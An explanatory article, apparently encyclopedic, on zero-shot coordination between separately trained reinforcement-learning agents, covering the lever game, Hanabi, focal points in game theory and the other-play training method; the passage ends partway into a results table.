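# Label-free coordination: cooperating with agents trained by the same algorithm from different random seeds

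## What it means to coordinate without shared labels

Label-free coordination is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Two agents learn the same cooperative task with the same algorithm but in separate training runs, and then have to do the task together the first time they meet. They often fail, although each does very well with the partner from its own run. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated the difficulty with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, the team receives its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, the team receives nothing.

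Two agents trained together soon settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1. A second run of the algorithm also earns 1, but nothing in the game distinguishes the nine levers from each other, so the second pair may well have settled on a different one. If one agent from each run is then paired with the other, the chance that they pull the same lever is one in nine, and their average payoff is about 0.11. Two agents that always pull the odd lever earn 0.9, whichever runs they come from. The odd lever is the better choice for agents from different runs because it is the only one that both can pick out from the payoffs alone. Hu and colleagues point out that it is also the only lever that an algorithm built to maximise its own team's score would never choose.

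Mixing the two approaches does not help. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the expected payoff is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is largest at q = 1. If all ten levers paid 1, no lever would stand out, and two strangers could do no better than pull at random, for an average payoff of 0.1.

All of this depends on the players having no common names for the levers. If both players had the same numbering of the levers from 1 to 10, the rule "pull lever 1" would earn a reward of 1 every time. A label is a name or number for an action, observation or state, and it does not affect rewards or what happens next. Software always contains labels because a computer has to store the levers in some order, but two firms that write their programs separately cannot assume they chose the same order.

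Driving is the usual practical example. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that must avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Robots that train together learn to swerve in compatible directions, but chance determines which directions they learn, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. Slowing down presumably takes a little longer, and it corresponds to the odd lever. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which meet on the road although separate companies developed them.

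Zero-shot coordination is the general aim of finding training methods whose separately trained agents work together the first time they meet. Developers may agree in advance on a general learning rule, but not one tailored to the game. Hayler and colleagues specify that developers must not share the resulting policies, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) adds that they must not agree on random seeds. Hu and colleagues proposed the first method, other-play, and Treutlein and colleagues formalized the problem a year later.

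### Policies, tasks and scores

A policy is one agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen and done so far. The rule may be fixed ("always pull lever 7") or give each action a probability. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent in the team. A convention is a way of acting that works only because the partner follows it too, like driving on the right.

The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state, which the agents may not be able to see in full. Each agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The actions together determine a reward, the same for everyone, and the probabilities of the next state. Written out, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple (N, S, A, P, R, O, Ω, b₀, T), where

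- N is the set of agents and S the set of states;
- A is the set of joint actions, one action per agent, and O the set of joint observations;
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after joint action a in state s;
- R(s, a) is the shared reward;
- Ω(o | s, a) is the probability of the observations o;
- b₀ is the probability distribution of the starting state, and T is the last time step.

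The lever game is nearly the smallest possible example. It has one state, one step, no observations, and ten actions for each player.

For a two-player joint policy π = (π₁, π₂), the expected return J(π₁, π₂) is the total reward the team earns on average. Self-play means training agents together or testing them with the partners they trained with. Self-play training adjusts π₁ and π₂ together to maximize J(π₁, π₂), and the self-play score (SP) of the resulting joint policy is J(π₁, π₂).

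Cross-play tests agents with partners from separate training runs. Let π and ρ be the joint policies from two runs. Their cross-play score is

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ].

The test averages two terms because the two players' roles in a game may differ. For example, one player may move first or see something that the other does not. The first term pairs the first agent from run A with the second agent from run B, and the second term pairs the first agent from run B with the second agent from run A.

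With more than two runs, researchers record the scores in a square grid, where each row is the run that supplies the first player and each column is the run that supplies the second. The diagonal entries are self-play scores and the rest are cross-play scores. Suppose three self-play runs of the lever game settle on levers 3, 3 and 7. Every diagonal entry is 1. Of the six other entries, the two that pair the first run with the second are also 1 and the remaining four are 0, so the average cross-play score is 1/3. Over many runs, this average would approach 1/9.

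The difference between the two averages is the SP-XP gap. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, read a small gap as a sign that agents coordinate as well with strangers as with familiar partners, and a large one as a sign that they lean on arbitrary conventions from training. The gap needs some care, though, because useless agents can have none at all:

| How each agent chooses | Average self-play | Average cross-play | SP-XP gap |
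|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on one of the nine better levers in training | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Pulls any of the ten levers at random | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Always pulls the odd lever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The goal is a high cross-play score. When that score is low, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores helps show whether the agents cannot do the task or can do it only with their own partners.

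### What a random seed changes

Training involves many random choices. The agents' policies are usually neural networks whose weights start at random values, and during training the agents try random actions to find out what reward they bring. The random seed is the number from which the computer generates all these choices. Changing the seed doesn't change the task or the algorithm.

The lever game shows how such a small change can decide the convention. If the partner currently pulls lever k with probability qₖ, then pulling lever k earns rₖqₖ on average, where rₖ is the lever's payoff. Among levers with the same payoff, the best choice is therefore the one the partner already pulls most. If the starting weights happen to make both agents pull lever 7 slightly more often than the rest, lever 7 pays off slightly more often. Learning then makes both agents pull it more, which makes it pay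 off more often still, until they pull nothing else. If the agents started out pulling every lever equally often and payoffs were calculated exactly, the nine better levers would stay equally likely forever. The seed's randomness breaks this tie, and a different seed can lead to a different lever. The tenth lever pays one tenth less, so the agents settle on it only if the starting weights strongly favour it.

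Hu and colleagues ran this experiment with 30 seeds. They computed the direction of each learning step exactly instead of estimating it from sample plays, so the runs differed only in their random starting policies. This difference was enough to make self-play agents fail to coordinate with agents from other runs, although they reached a payoff of 1 with their own partners. In larger tasks, sampling adds more randomness. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) note in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that random starting weights and noisy learning steps typically allow many different end points.

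Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, recorded where agents ended up in a spatial task similar to the lever game. Two agents have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks, to the north, south, east and west. They trained twenty self-play policies, in five groups of four seeds, and ran each policy with itself for twenty episodes. Most policies went to a single landmark nearly every time, though a few divided their visits between two. In one group, the four policies covered all four landmarks between them, while in another, all four favoured west.

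Teiletche and colleagues present this as a shortage of variety, because their groups covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. But four random picks would cover about as many, 2.73 on average. Of the twenty policies, seven favour the west landmark, six the south, four the east and three the north, so 45 of the 190 possible pairs (24 percent) share a favourite, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. In this task, at least, a self-play run chooses its meeting place roughly at random.

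### Why the trouble spares chess and poker

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker without anyone having to worry about which seed their opponents came from. These successes are in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games can have many optimal strategies, and separate runs can find different ones, but this does no harm. Every such game has a value v, the amount the first player wins on average when both sides play optimally. An optimal strategy for the first player secures at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and an optimal strategy for the second player holds the first to at most v. The average result is therefore v whichever optimal strategies the two sides use.

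Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called this property interchangeability. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The equilibria of a game are interchangeable if each player can take their strategy from a different equilibrium and the resulting combination is still an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games always meet this condition, but a simple coordination game that Nash listed as "unsolvable" does not. Each player in that game has two options, and both earn 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Matching on the first option is an equilibrium, and so is matching on the second, but if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both lose 10.

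In a zero-sum game, optimal strategies are interchangeable only against optimal opponents. Against a weak player, one may win more than another, but each guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. In the lever game, every single lever earns 0 with the wrong partner, and the best such guarantee, from pulling the levers almost evenly at random, is only about 0.1.

### Partners who also expect strangers

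An older line of research, ad hoc teamwork, also deals with unfamiliar partners. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition from a 2010 challenge by Peter Stone and colleagues to build an agent that works efficiently and robustly with unknown teammates on tasks to which all of them can contribute. The designer controls one agent, the learner, and cannot change the teammates. The agents do not practice together beforehand. The teammates share the common goal but may also have their own aims, like a forward in a pick-up football match whose contract pays a bonus for goals.

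Ad hoc teamwork allows partners of any kind, while zero-shot coordination assumes that every partner comes from a method that also aims at success with strangers. Hu and colleagues and Treutlein and colleagues both stress this difference. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives identical rewards, which is correct but leaves out the difference in partners.

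This changes the best choice in the lever game, even though the rewards are the same in both cases. If the partners come from ordinary self-play runs, spread evenly over the nine better levers, the odd lever earns nothing because none of them ever pulls it, while each of the nine earns 1/9 on average. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that an agent trained for such partners would pull the nine at random, though any other way of choosing among the nine would do equally well. If the partners instead come from a method designed for play with strangers, they can reason from the payoffs to the odd lever, and the best reply is to pull it too, for a reward of 0.9. If a share p of the partners pull the odd lever and the rest come from self-play, the odd lever earns 0.9p on average and any other earns (1 − p)/9, so the odd lever is the better choice once p exceeds about 11 percent.

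Ad hoc teamwork also usually lets the learner find out how its teammates play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) recommends letting an agent watch ten games between its future teammates before it joins them. With the levers, a single game would be enough, since the newcomer could copy the lever the others pull. In zero-shot coordination, the agent has no such games to watch, and its policy is fixed before it meets its partners.

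The assumption that partners were trained by the same algorithm is strong, because it excludes people and most existing programs. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes ad hoc teamwork as the natural next step once agents can coordinate with partners that meet this assumption.

### The rules of Hanabi

Researchers compare methods mostly by their scores in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. A hand has five cards in games with two or three players and four cards in games with four or five.

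On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. A hint costs one of the team's eight information tokens, and with no tokens left, nobody can give one.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card, draws a new one and recovers a token.
- **Play.** The player puts down a card, possibly without knowing what it is. If it is the next card for its stack, it stays there, and completing a stack recovers a token. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

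The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25.

Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, however many cards it has played. In much of the research, the team keeps its points instead, as in the games Hu and colleagues ran with human players. Bard and colleagues expected the choice to make little difference in self-play, where nobody misreads a signal, but found that it matters considerably when strangers play together. Scores from two papers are comparable only if lost games are scored the same way in both.

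Hanabi players cannot give enough hints to spell everything out. Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints, while the team wants to play 25 cards and must know both the colour and the rank of a card to be certain about it. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Someone who points out a single red card early in the game probably means "play it", since they would otherwise have little reason to mention it. Two people can arrive at that reading without having agreed on it. Self-play agents also develop codes that nobody could work out. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in the hand, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

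The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, like the nine better levers in the lever game. Swapping red and blue throughout the deck leaves the game unchanged, as does any of the 120 ways of rearranging the colours. The ranks are not interchangeable, because a 1 has to come before a 2. A code that gives red a meaning of its own therefore depends on a label, and an agent from another run cannot infer that meaning from the rules.

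Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents' average score fell from 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with to 2.52 with one another.

How much the runs differ also depends on the learning method. Bard and colleagues trained one kind of agent that remembers the game so far. Its runs varied widely in quality, with roughly a third of the two-player agents stuck below 15 points, and even runs with similar scores could learn very different codes. One run used colour hints to mark the fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. When paired with each other, even the ten best of these agents scored far below their self-play level, some close to zero with every partner. A second kind, called Rainbow, remembers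 only the last action. Its runs all learned nearly the same strategy, hinting mostly by rank to signal that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the short memory left few codes to choose from, and that the runs in effect began learning from the same point, because they lost nearly every game in their early random play and so learned to expect a score of about zero from any action.

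## Coordination without common labels in game theory, 1960 to 2019

Economists studied this kind of problem in people decades before anyone trained agents on it. People often coordinate well without having agreed on anything. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. Any time and place would do as long as both chose it, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out enough that each player expects the other to choose it.

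In another of Schelling's questions, three players each wrote down the letters A, B and C in some order, and they won only if all three wrote the same order. Nine of the 12 people in the first role wrote ABC, as did 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. If one person were drawn at random from each role, all three would have written ABC about 55 percent of the time, compared with a 1 in 36 chance of agreement if each player picked one of the six possible orders at random.

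The alphabet makes this possible. If each player had private names for the three letters, no order would stand out and the success rate would fall back to one in 36. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games*, studied games of this type, in which only the labels on the strategies distinguish one equilibrium from another. They tested whether players find focal points through shared ideas of what is salient. In their experiments and several later ones, focal points based on labels worked very well when every way of matching paid the same.

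Crawford's *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction* distinguishes structural from contextual principles that players can use to coordinate. Structural principles depend only on the players, their options, their information and their payoffs, as when players choose the odd lever because of its payoff. Contextual principles also depend on things like the game's presentation or social setting, as when players go to Grand Central. Label-free coordination allows only structural principles, but language-model agents can also use contextual ones because their actions often have meaningful names.

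Shared labels do not always help. Crawford compares two driving games in which drivers from a large population meet in random pairs, and actions that earn more become more common over time. In the first game, two drivers meet head-on and choose Left or Right, and each earns 1 if they choose the same word. The population ends up all on one side, and every meeting succeeds. In the second game, the drivers meet at a crossroads and choose Go or Stop, and each earns 1 if they choose different words. Stop earns more than Go when more than half the drivers go, and less when fewer than half do, so the population settles at half and half, and half of all meetings fail. The games have the same structure, since swapping the two words for one of the drivers turns one game into the other. Meetings at the crossroads fail because the drivers have no way to tell which of them should go first.

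### A solution that ignores names

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium leaves open which one rational players should expect. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a procedure that picks one for any game. They required that the choice not depend on how anyone had labelled the game. Let f(G) be the equilibrium that the procedure picks for game G, and let φ be an isomorphism from G to another game G′, meaning a relabelling that turns one into the other. The requirement is then

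f(G′) = φ(f(G)).

When φ is a symmetry, meaning a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, G′ is the same game as G, so f(G) = φ(f(G)). The chosen equilibrium must therefore stay the same under every symmetry. If ten levers all have a payoff of 1, any reordering of the levers is a symmetry, and the only equilibrium that meets this condition is for both players to pull each lever with probability 1/10.

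In the original lever game, three equilibria treat the nine better levers alike:

- both players pull the odd lever, for 0.9;
- both pull the nine better levers at random, for 1/9, or about 0.11;
- both pull the odd lever with probability 0.11 and otherwise one of the nine at random, for 0.099.

Harsanyi and Selten used two criteria, which can conflict, to choose among equilibria. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone, and risk dominance favours the one that is safer for players who are unsure what the others will do. In the lever game, payoff dominance selects the odd lever from the three equilibria above.

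Real players do not reliably treat equivalent options alike. In one laboratory game, three players each chose one of two options, and the best reward went to a player who chose an option alone. Harsanyi and Selten's theory predicts that every player will choose each option with equal probability, but only about a quarter of the participants did so.

### Using early mistakes as labels

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, asked how much better than random choice two players can do if they play the same game repeatedly but have no common names for their actions. After each round, each player sees what the other did and whether their choices matched.

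Crawford and Haller considered only strategies they called attainable, which treat actions alike as long as nothing distinguishes them. Players whose positions are indistinguishable must also use the same strategy. These conditions rule out "pull lever 1" at the start but allow "pull the lever we matched on last time", because both players can identify that lever from their shared history.

A failed first round can help players coordinate, as in a game with three identical levers. Each player first pulls a lever at random, and they match one time in three. Suppose instead that one pulls lever a and the other pulls lever b. They will miss again if both repeat their choices or if each switches to the lever the other pulled. But both can identify the third lever as the only one neither has pulled, without needing a label for it, so they pull it and are certain to match. With this strategy, the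 first match takes 1⅔ rounds on average.

Matching is harder with two levers than with three, because a miss leaves no untouched lever for both players to choose next. Each player can only stay or switch, and they match only if one stays while the other switches. They have no way to settle who should do which, so each has to toss a coin, as two people do in effect when they keep stepping the same way to get past each other on a pavement. The first match takes two rounds on average, and no number of rounds guarantees it.

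Crawford and Haller essentially found these two solutions. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, worked out the fastest methods for any number of levers in a version that ends at the first match:

| Identical levers | Fewest rounds to a match, on average | Fewest rounds that guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No guarantee possible |
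| 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | No guarantee possible |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | No guarantee possible |
| 7 | 2.71 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.8 | No guarantee possible |

Two methods account for most of the table. The first, which Kuusisto and Rönnholm call loop avoidance, extends the three-lever solution, with both players choosing at random among the levers that neither has pulled. Each miss removes two levers, so with an odd number of levers the players eventually have only one left. The second method, called wait-or-move, works for any number. After a first miss, each player tosses a coin between repeating their own lever and moving to the one their partner pulled. Every later round then succeeds with probability 1/2, so a match takes two more rounds on average. With m levers, the average is

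(1/m) × 1 + (1 − 1/m) × 3 = 3 − 2/m,

which stays below three however many levers there are.

Except with four levers, where infinitely many methods are equally good, a single method is fastest on average, and Kuusisto and Rönnholm argue that rational players should therefore adopt it. But the players must also agree on whether to minimise the average or the worst-case number of rounds, because the two goals can require different methods. With seven levers, wait-or-move takes 2.71 rounds on average but could go on forever, while loop avoidance takes 3 on average but always succeeds by the fourth round.

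Repetition can also change the best choice when the levers differ in value. In the original lever game, players who always pull the odd lever give up 0.1 in every round. They could instead use wait-or-move on the nine better levers and then keep to the first lever they match on. They would go about 1.8 rounds without reward on average but earn 1 in every round after that, so this plan does better in games of at least 18 rounds.

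Crawford and Haller describe past successes at coordinating as precedents that serve as focal points. They also found games in which players following an optimal strategy sometimes choose an action that has a lower payoff than another whatever the partner does, because the result may give them a useful precedent.

People reason this way only some of the time. Blume and Gneezy (1998), in *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, found evidence of optimal learning when the task demanded little thought and participants saw limited information. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks hindered optimal learning, and some participants did not use the optimal strategy even when only one strategy was optimal.

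### What to do after the first success

Players of the two-lever game face a further difficulty once they have matched. They can both pull the same lever again or both switch to the other one, which they can now identify as the lever they did not match on. Crawford and Haller say that players can keep coordinating either by repeating their actions or by alternating between the two matching pairs. Players earn the full reward in every round if they both follow the same fixed pattern of staying and switching, and there are 2ⁿ such patterns for the next n rounds.

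Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that this leaves the players with another coordination problem. Each pattern is optimal if both players follow it, but if one player repeats and the other alternates, they will fail to coordinate in the next round. Crawford and Haller assume that the players choose an optimal pair of strategies together. Goyal and Janssen reply that each player chooses alone, so when several pairs are equally good, the two players may choose strategies from different pairs. If one pattern were more prominent, it could help them choose the same one, but they would then be relying on a focal point among strategies instead of among levers.

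The objection does not apply to the three-lever game. If the players match in the first round, nothing distinguishes the two remaining levers, so they cannot plan to switch to one of them. If they first match in the second round, the other two levers differ only in which player pulled them, and players who must use the same rule cannot use that difference to match. Their only remaining option is to repeat the lever they matched on. Goyal and Janssen find that this uniqueness also holds with five levers if the players give little weight to future rounds, but not with two, four, or six or more.

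Even with more experience, players cannot remove the ambiguity by logic alone. Ten repeats in a row fit both a partner who always repeats and one who repeats ten times and then switches. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule eventually predict each other correctly, provided their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. Goyal and Janssen answer that arbitrary beliefs cannot meet this condition because there are far too many possible patterns, so the players would already need a shared sense of which patterns are reasonable.

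The objection is probably weaker between people than it sounds, because repeating is much simpler than alternating and most people would expect it. A learning algorithm that compares strategies only by reward does not favor repeating for these reasons, and different runs may learn different patterns. Other-play has this problem in the two-stage lever game that Treutlein and colleagues devised in 2021.

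*Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) describes the same higher-level problem in repeated games where the players must take different roles. Many conventions are equally good when the players' interests coincide completely, but a slight conflict of interest often makes one convention better than all the others. Fully cooperative tasks are therefore harder in this respect.

### From repeated games to sequential tasks

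Every round of a lever game starts from the same situation, but in most tasks an action also changes what happens next. In 1999 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed a procedure for such tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues summarise. It applies to fully cooperative games in which every agent sees the complete state and the agents could not coordinate beforehand. The procedure finds the best joint actions with dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. If several joint actions are equally good, each agent chooses at random among its own actions in them until the agents' choices together form one of these joint actions.

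This needs no common labels, but it can be slow. If two agents have ten equally good ways to match in some state and choose uniformly each time, they learn nothing from their misses, so they need ten attempts on average, compared with 2.8 for wait-or-move. It also works only if the agents face the same state repeatedly and a miss does no lasting damage.

Claudia Goldman and colleagues (2007) studied the harder case in which each agent sees only part of the state. The agents can send each other messages that have no direct effect on the task, but have not agreed beforehand on what the messages mean. According to Treutlein and colleagues, each agent learns to interpret its partner's messages, and the agents then use messages to report observations and suggest actions.

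Leshno and Sudan (2013) show that learning a language in this way is itself a repeated coordination game. They prove that two players following deterministic rules cannot be sure of reaching a common interpretation unless they start with some asymmetry. Players with two identical levers face the same obstacle, and can only toss coins until one stays and the other switches. Leshno and Sudan also find that even a small amount of initial coordination can be enough to build on.

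None of this work provided a practical method for a game like Hanabi. Harsanyi and Selten's theory covers games in general, and later researchers adapted it to games with many states, but Treutlein and colleagues judge that computing its solution would be infeasible for large games. Treating equivalent actions alike requires knowing which actions are equivalent, and Kuusisto and Rönnholm note that this is hard to compute for large games, even those with only one round. Boutilier's procedure requires players to see the full state, but Hanabi players cannot see their own cards. Two Hanabi agents meeting for the first time also have only one game in which to score, and a misread hint can lose them a life before they can learn from it.

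## Other-play, the first training method, 2020

In 2020, Hu and colleagues introduced a practical method and gave the problem its modern form. They imagined several AI designers whose separately built agents will have to cooperate on tasks that nobody knows in advance. The designers can agree only on a learning rule, a general procedure that takes any cooperative task and returns a policy. Hu and colleagues asked which rule the designers should choose.

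Other-play is a small change to self-play. In self-play, an agent trains with a partner whose habits stay the same from game to game, so it can learn to depend on them. In other-play, the partner still follows the same policy, but a random relabelling of the task before every game changes its arbitrary habits. An agent that depends on those habits loses reward, so it tends to learn a policy that works without them.

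### Relabelling a task and a policy

To reshuffle only the arbitrary habits, one needs an exact account of which relabellings leave the task as it was. Hu and colleagues define a symmetry φ as a one-to-one relabelling of the states, actions and observations that satisfies three conditions:

- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), so the world moves between states as before;
- R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a), so rewards stay the same;
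- Ω(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = Ω(o | s, a), so the agents see what they would have seen, under new names.

Treutlein and colleagues later also required φ to preserve the probabilities of the starting states. Φ is the set of all symmetries of a task, and it always includes the relabelling that changes nothing. In the lever game, Φ contains the 362,880 ways to reorder the nine better levers.

A symmetry also turns one policy into another. Let τ be an agent's history, meaning everything it has seen and done so far, and let φ(τ) be the same history with every item relabelled. If π gives action a some probability after history τ, the relabelled policy φ(π) gives the same probability to action φ(a) after history φ(τ):

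φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ).

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a grid whose goal is in the middle. Flipping the grid top to bottom is a symmetry if the actions "up" and "down" are also swapped. A policy of going up first from the bottom left corner is then relabelled as a policy of going down first from the top left corner. The two policies reach the goal equally fast.

In the lever game, the symmetry that swaps levers 3 and 7 turns "always pull lever 3" into "always pull lever 7". No symmetry of the game changes "always pull the odd lever".

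### The other-play objective

Self-play searches for the joint policy with the highest return J(π₁, π₂). Other-play searches for the one with the highest value of

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where E_φ is the average over all symmetries in Φ, each equally likely. The first agent plays its policy as it stands, and the second plays a random relabelling of its own.

A game with three levers is small enough to work through by hand. Levers a and b give a reward of 1 and lever c gives 0.9, so the game has only two symmetries, one that changes nothing and one that swaps a and b.

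| Joint policy | Return, partner unchanged | Return, partner's a and b swapped | Other-play value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pull a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First pulls a, second pulls b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both pull c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first row has the highest self-play value, and the third has the highest other-play value. The first two rows differ only in the names a and b, so they have the same other-play value, even though the agents always match in one and never in the other. With all ten levers, a convention of meeting at one of the nine better levers has an other-play value of 1/9, compared with 0.9 for the odd lever.

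The formula relabels only one of the two players, but Hu and colleagues prove that relabelling both independently gives the same expected return. Let π_Φ be the joint policy in which each player privately draws a symmetry uniformly at random before the game and follows its own policy, relabelled by that symmetry, until the game ends. The theorem is that J_OP(π) = J(π_Φ), and its proof uses two facts.

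The first is that relabelling both players with the same symmetry leaves their return unchanged:

J(π₁, π₂) = J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)).

Relabelling does not change the rules of the task, so every course of play has the same probability and total reward as its relabelled counterpart.

The second fact is that applying one fixed symmetry φ after each symmetry in Φ gives back all of Φ in a different order. Each result is in Φ because two symmetries applied in turn make another symmetry. Because φ can be undone, different symmetries give different results, so every symmetry in Φ appears exactly once.

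The proof starts from the definition, with the random symmetry now written as φ₂:

J_OP(π) = E_φ₂ [ J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) ].

By the first fact, applying a further symmetry φ₁ to both players changes nothing. This is true for every φ₁, so it is also true on average when φ₁ is random:

= E_φ₁,φ₂ [ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁φ₂(π₂)) ].

Now hold φ₁ fixed. As φ₂ runs through all the symmetries, the combination φ₁φ₂ runs through all of them too, by the second fact, and each is still equally likely. Replacing φ₁φ₂ with φ₂ therefore leaves the average the same:

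= E_φ₁,φ₂ [ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ].

Each player now has its own independent random symmetry, which is the definition of π_Φ, so the last expression equals J(π_Φ).

In the three-lever game, for example, if the policy is "both pull a" and each player relabels it at random, each pulls a or b with equal probability. They match half the time and earn 0.5 on average, as in the table.

Treutlein and colleagues show that one can write a mixture of this kind as a single policy that chooses its actions at random. This policy is symmetry-equivariant, meaning that applying any symmetry of the task leaves it unchanged. A symmetry-equivariant policy has the same return in self-play and in other-play. Other-play therefore searches for the highest return such policies can reach. Harsanyi and Selten similarly required an equilibrium to stay the same under every symmetry of a game. Treutlein and colleagues also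 generalised the objective to tasks in which the agents have different actions or can exchange roles.

### Why designers would agree on it

Hu and colleagues treat the choice of a learning rule as a game between the agents' designers. They call a pair of rules a meta-equilibrium if neither designer can raise the expected payoff by changing only their own rule, and they argue that the best meta-equilibrium is for both designers to use other-play.

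A learning rule that cannot use labels cannot favour a policy over its relabelled versions, so it must produce each of them with equal probability. Suppose the first designer's rule produces the policy π₁ and the second designer's produces ρ₂. When the two agents meet, each is in effect a uniform mixture of relabelled policies. By the theorem above, they earn J_OP(π₁, ρ₂) on average, which is at most the maximum of J_OP. If both designers use other-play, they reach that maximum. Neither designer can then gain by switching to another rule, and no other pair of rules can earn more on average.

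The designers' agreement matters because both using self-play is also a meta-equilibrium in the lever game. Self-play earns them only 1/9, but if just one of them switched to other-play, that designer would earn nothing.

This argument assumes that only one joint policy, apart from relabelling, achieves the maximum. If so, two designers who both use other-play reach the maximum, because their agents are two halves of the same joint policy. If two different joint policies tie for the maximum, the first agent may come from one and the second from the other, and together they may earn much less. Hu and colleagues did not state this assumption. Treutlein and colleagues pointed it out a year later and found a game in which it fails.

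### Training with mismatched labels

Implementing other-play requires little more than a translation layer between each agent and the game. At the start of every training game, the computer independently draws a random symmetry for each agent. Throughout the game, it uses that symmetry to relabel everything the agent observes and translates the agent's actions back to the original labels. The agents learn with an ordinary self-play algorithm and are not told which symmetries the computer drew.

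In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. Suppose that in one game the first agent sees the true colours while the second sees every red card as green. If the first agent hints that two of its partner's cards are red, the second receives a hint that the same two cards are green. The second agent also sees the red stack on the table as green, so the hint still correctly shows which stack the cards belong to. But suppose the first agent uses red hints to mean "discard your oldest card". Over many games, its red hint reaches the partner as each of the five colours equally often, so the partner cannot distinguish it from other colour hints by colour. The code therefore brings no reward, and training does not reinforce it.

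The two agents must draw their symmetries separately. If both saw the same rearrangement, their return would be the same as in ordinary self-play, by the first fact in the proof, and a code that gave red a special meaning would still work. Each rearrangement must also last for a whole game. If the colours changed from turn to turn, an agent could not connect a hint with the stacks it sees on later turns.

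Hu and colleagues compare the procedure to domain randomisation, in which developers deliberately vary irrelevant features of the training data. For example, an object detector trained on pictures from many camera angles learns to recognise an object from any of them. Other-play similarly varies how the partner breaks the task's symmetries.

Training on the other-play objective may not maximise it. Hu and colleagues describe the end points of training as joint policies in which each agent's policy is a best reply to random relabellings of the other's. The lever game has more than one such end point, and two agents can get stuck choosing among the nine higher-paying levers, earning 1/9 on average. In the experiment with 30 seeds, however, they report that other-play agents coordinated on the odd lever, earning 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs.

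### Scores in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD. In SAD, agents try random moves during training, but each also sees which move its partner would have made without the randomness, so the random moves don't obscure the signals between them. Hu and colleagues also used a version with a Hanabi-specific auxiliary task, in which the network predicts whether each card in the agent's own hand is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

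They trained twelve models with each of four methods: SAD alone, SAD with other-play, SAD with the auxiliary task, and SAD with both. Each set of twelve had three seeds for each of four network designs. Every model played 10,000 games with every model trained by the same method. Wolski and colleagues note that hardly any later work varied even the network design. Most researchers have trained a single implementation with different seeds.

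| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
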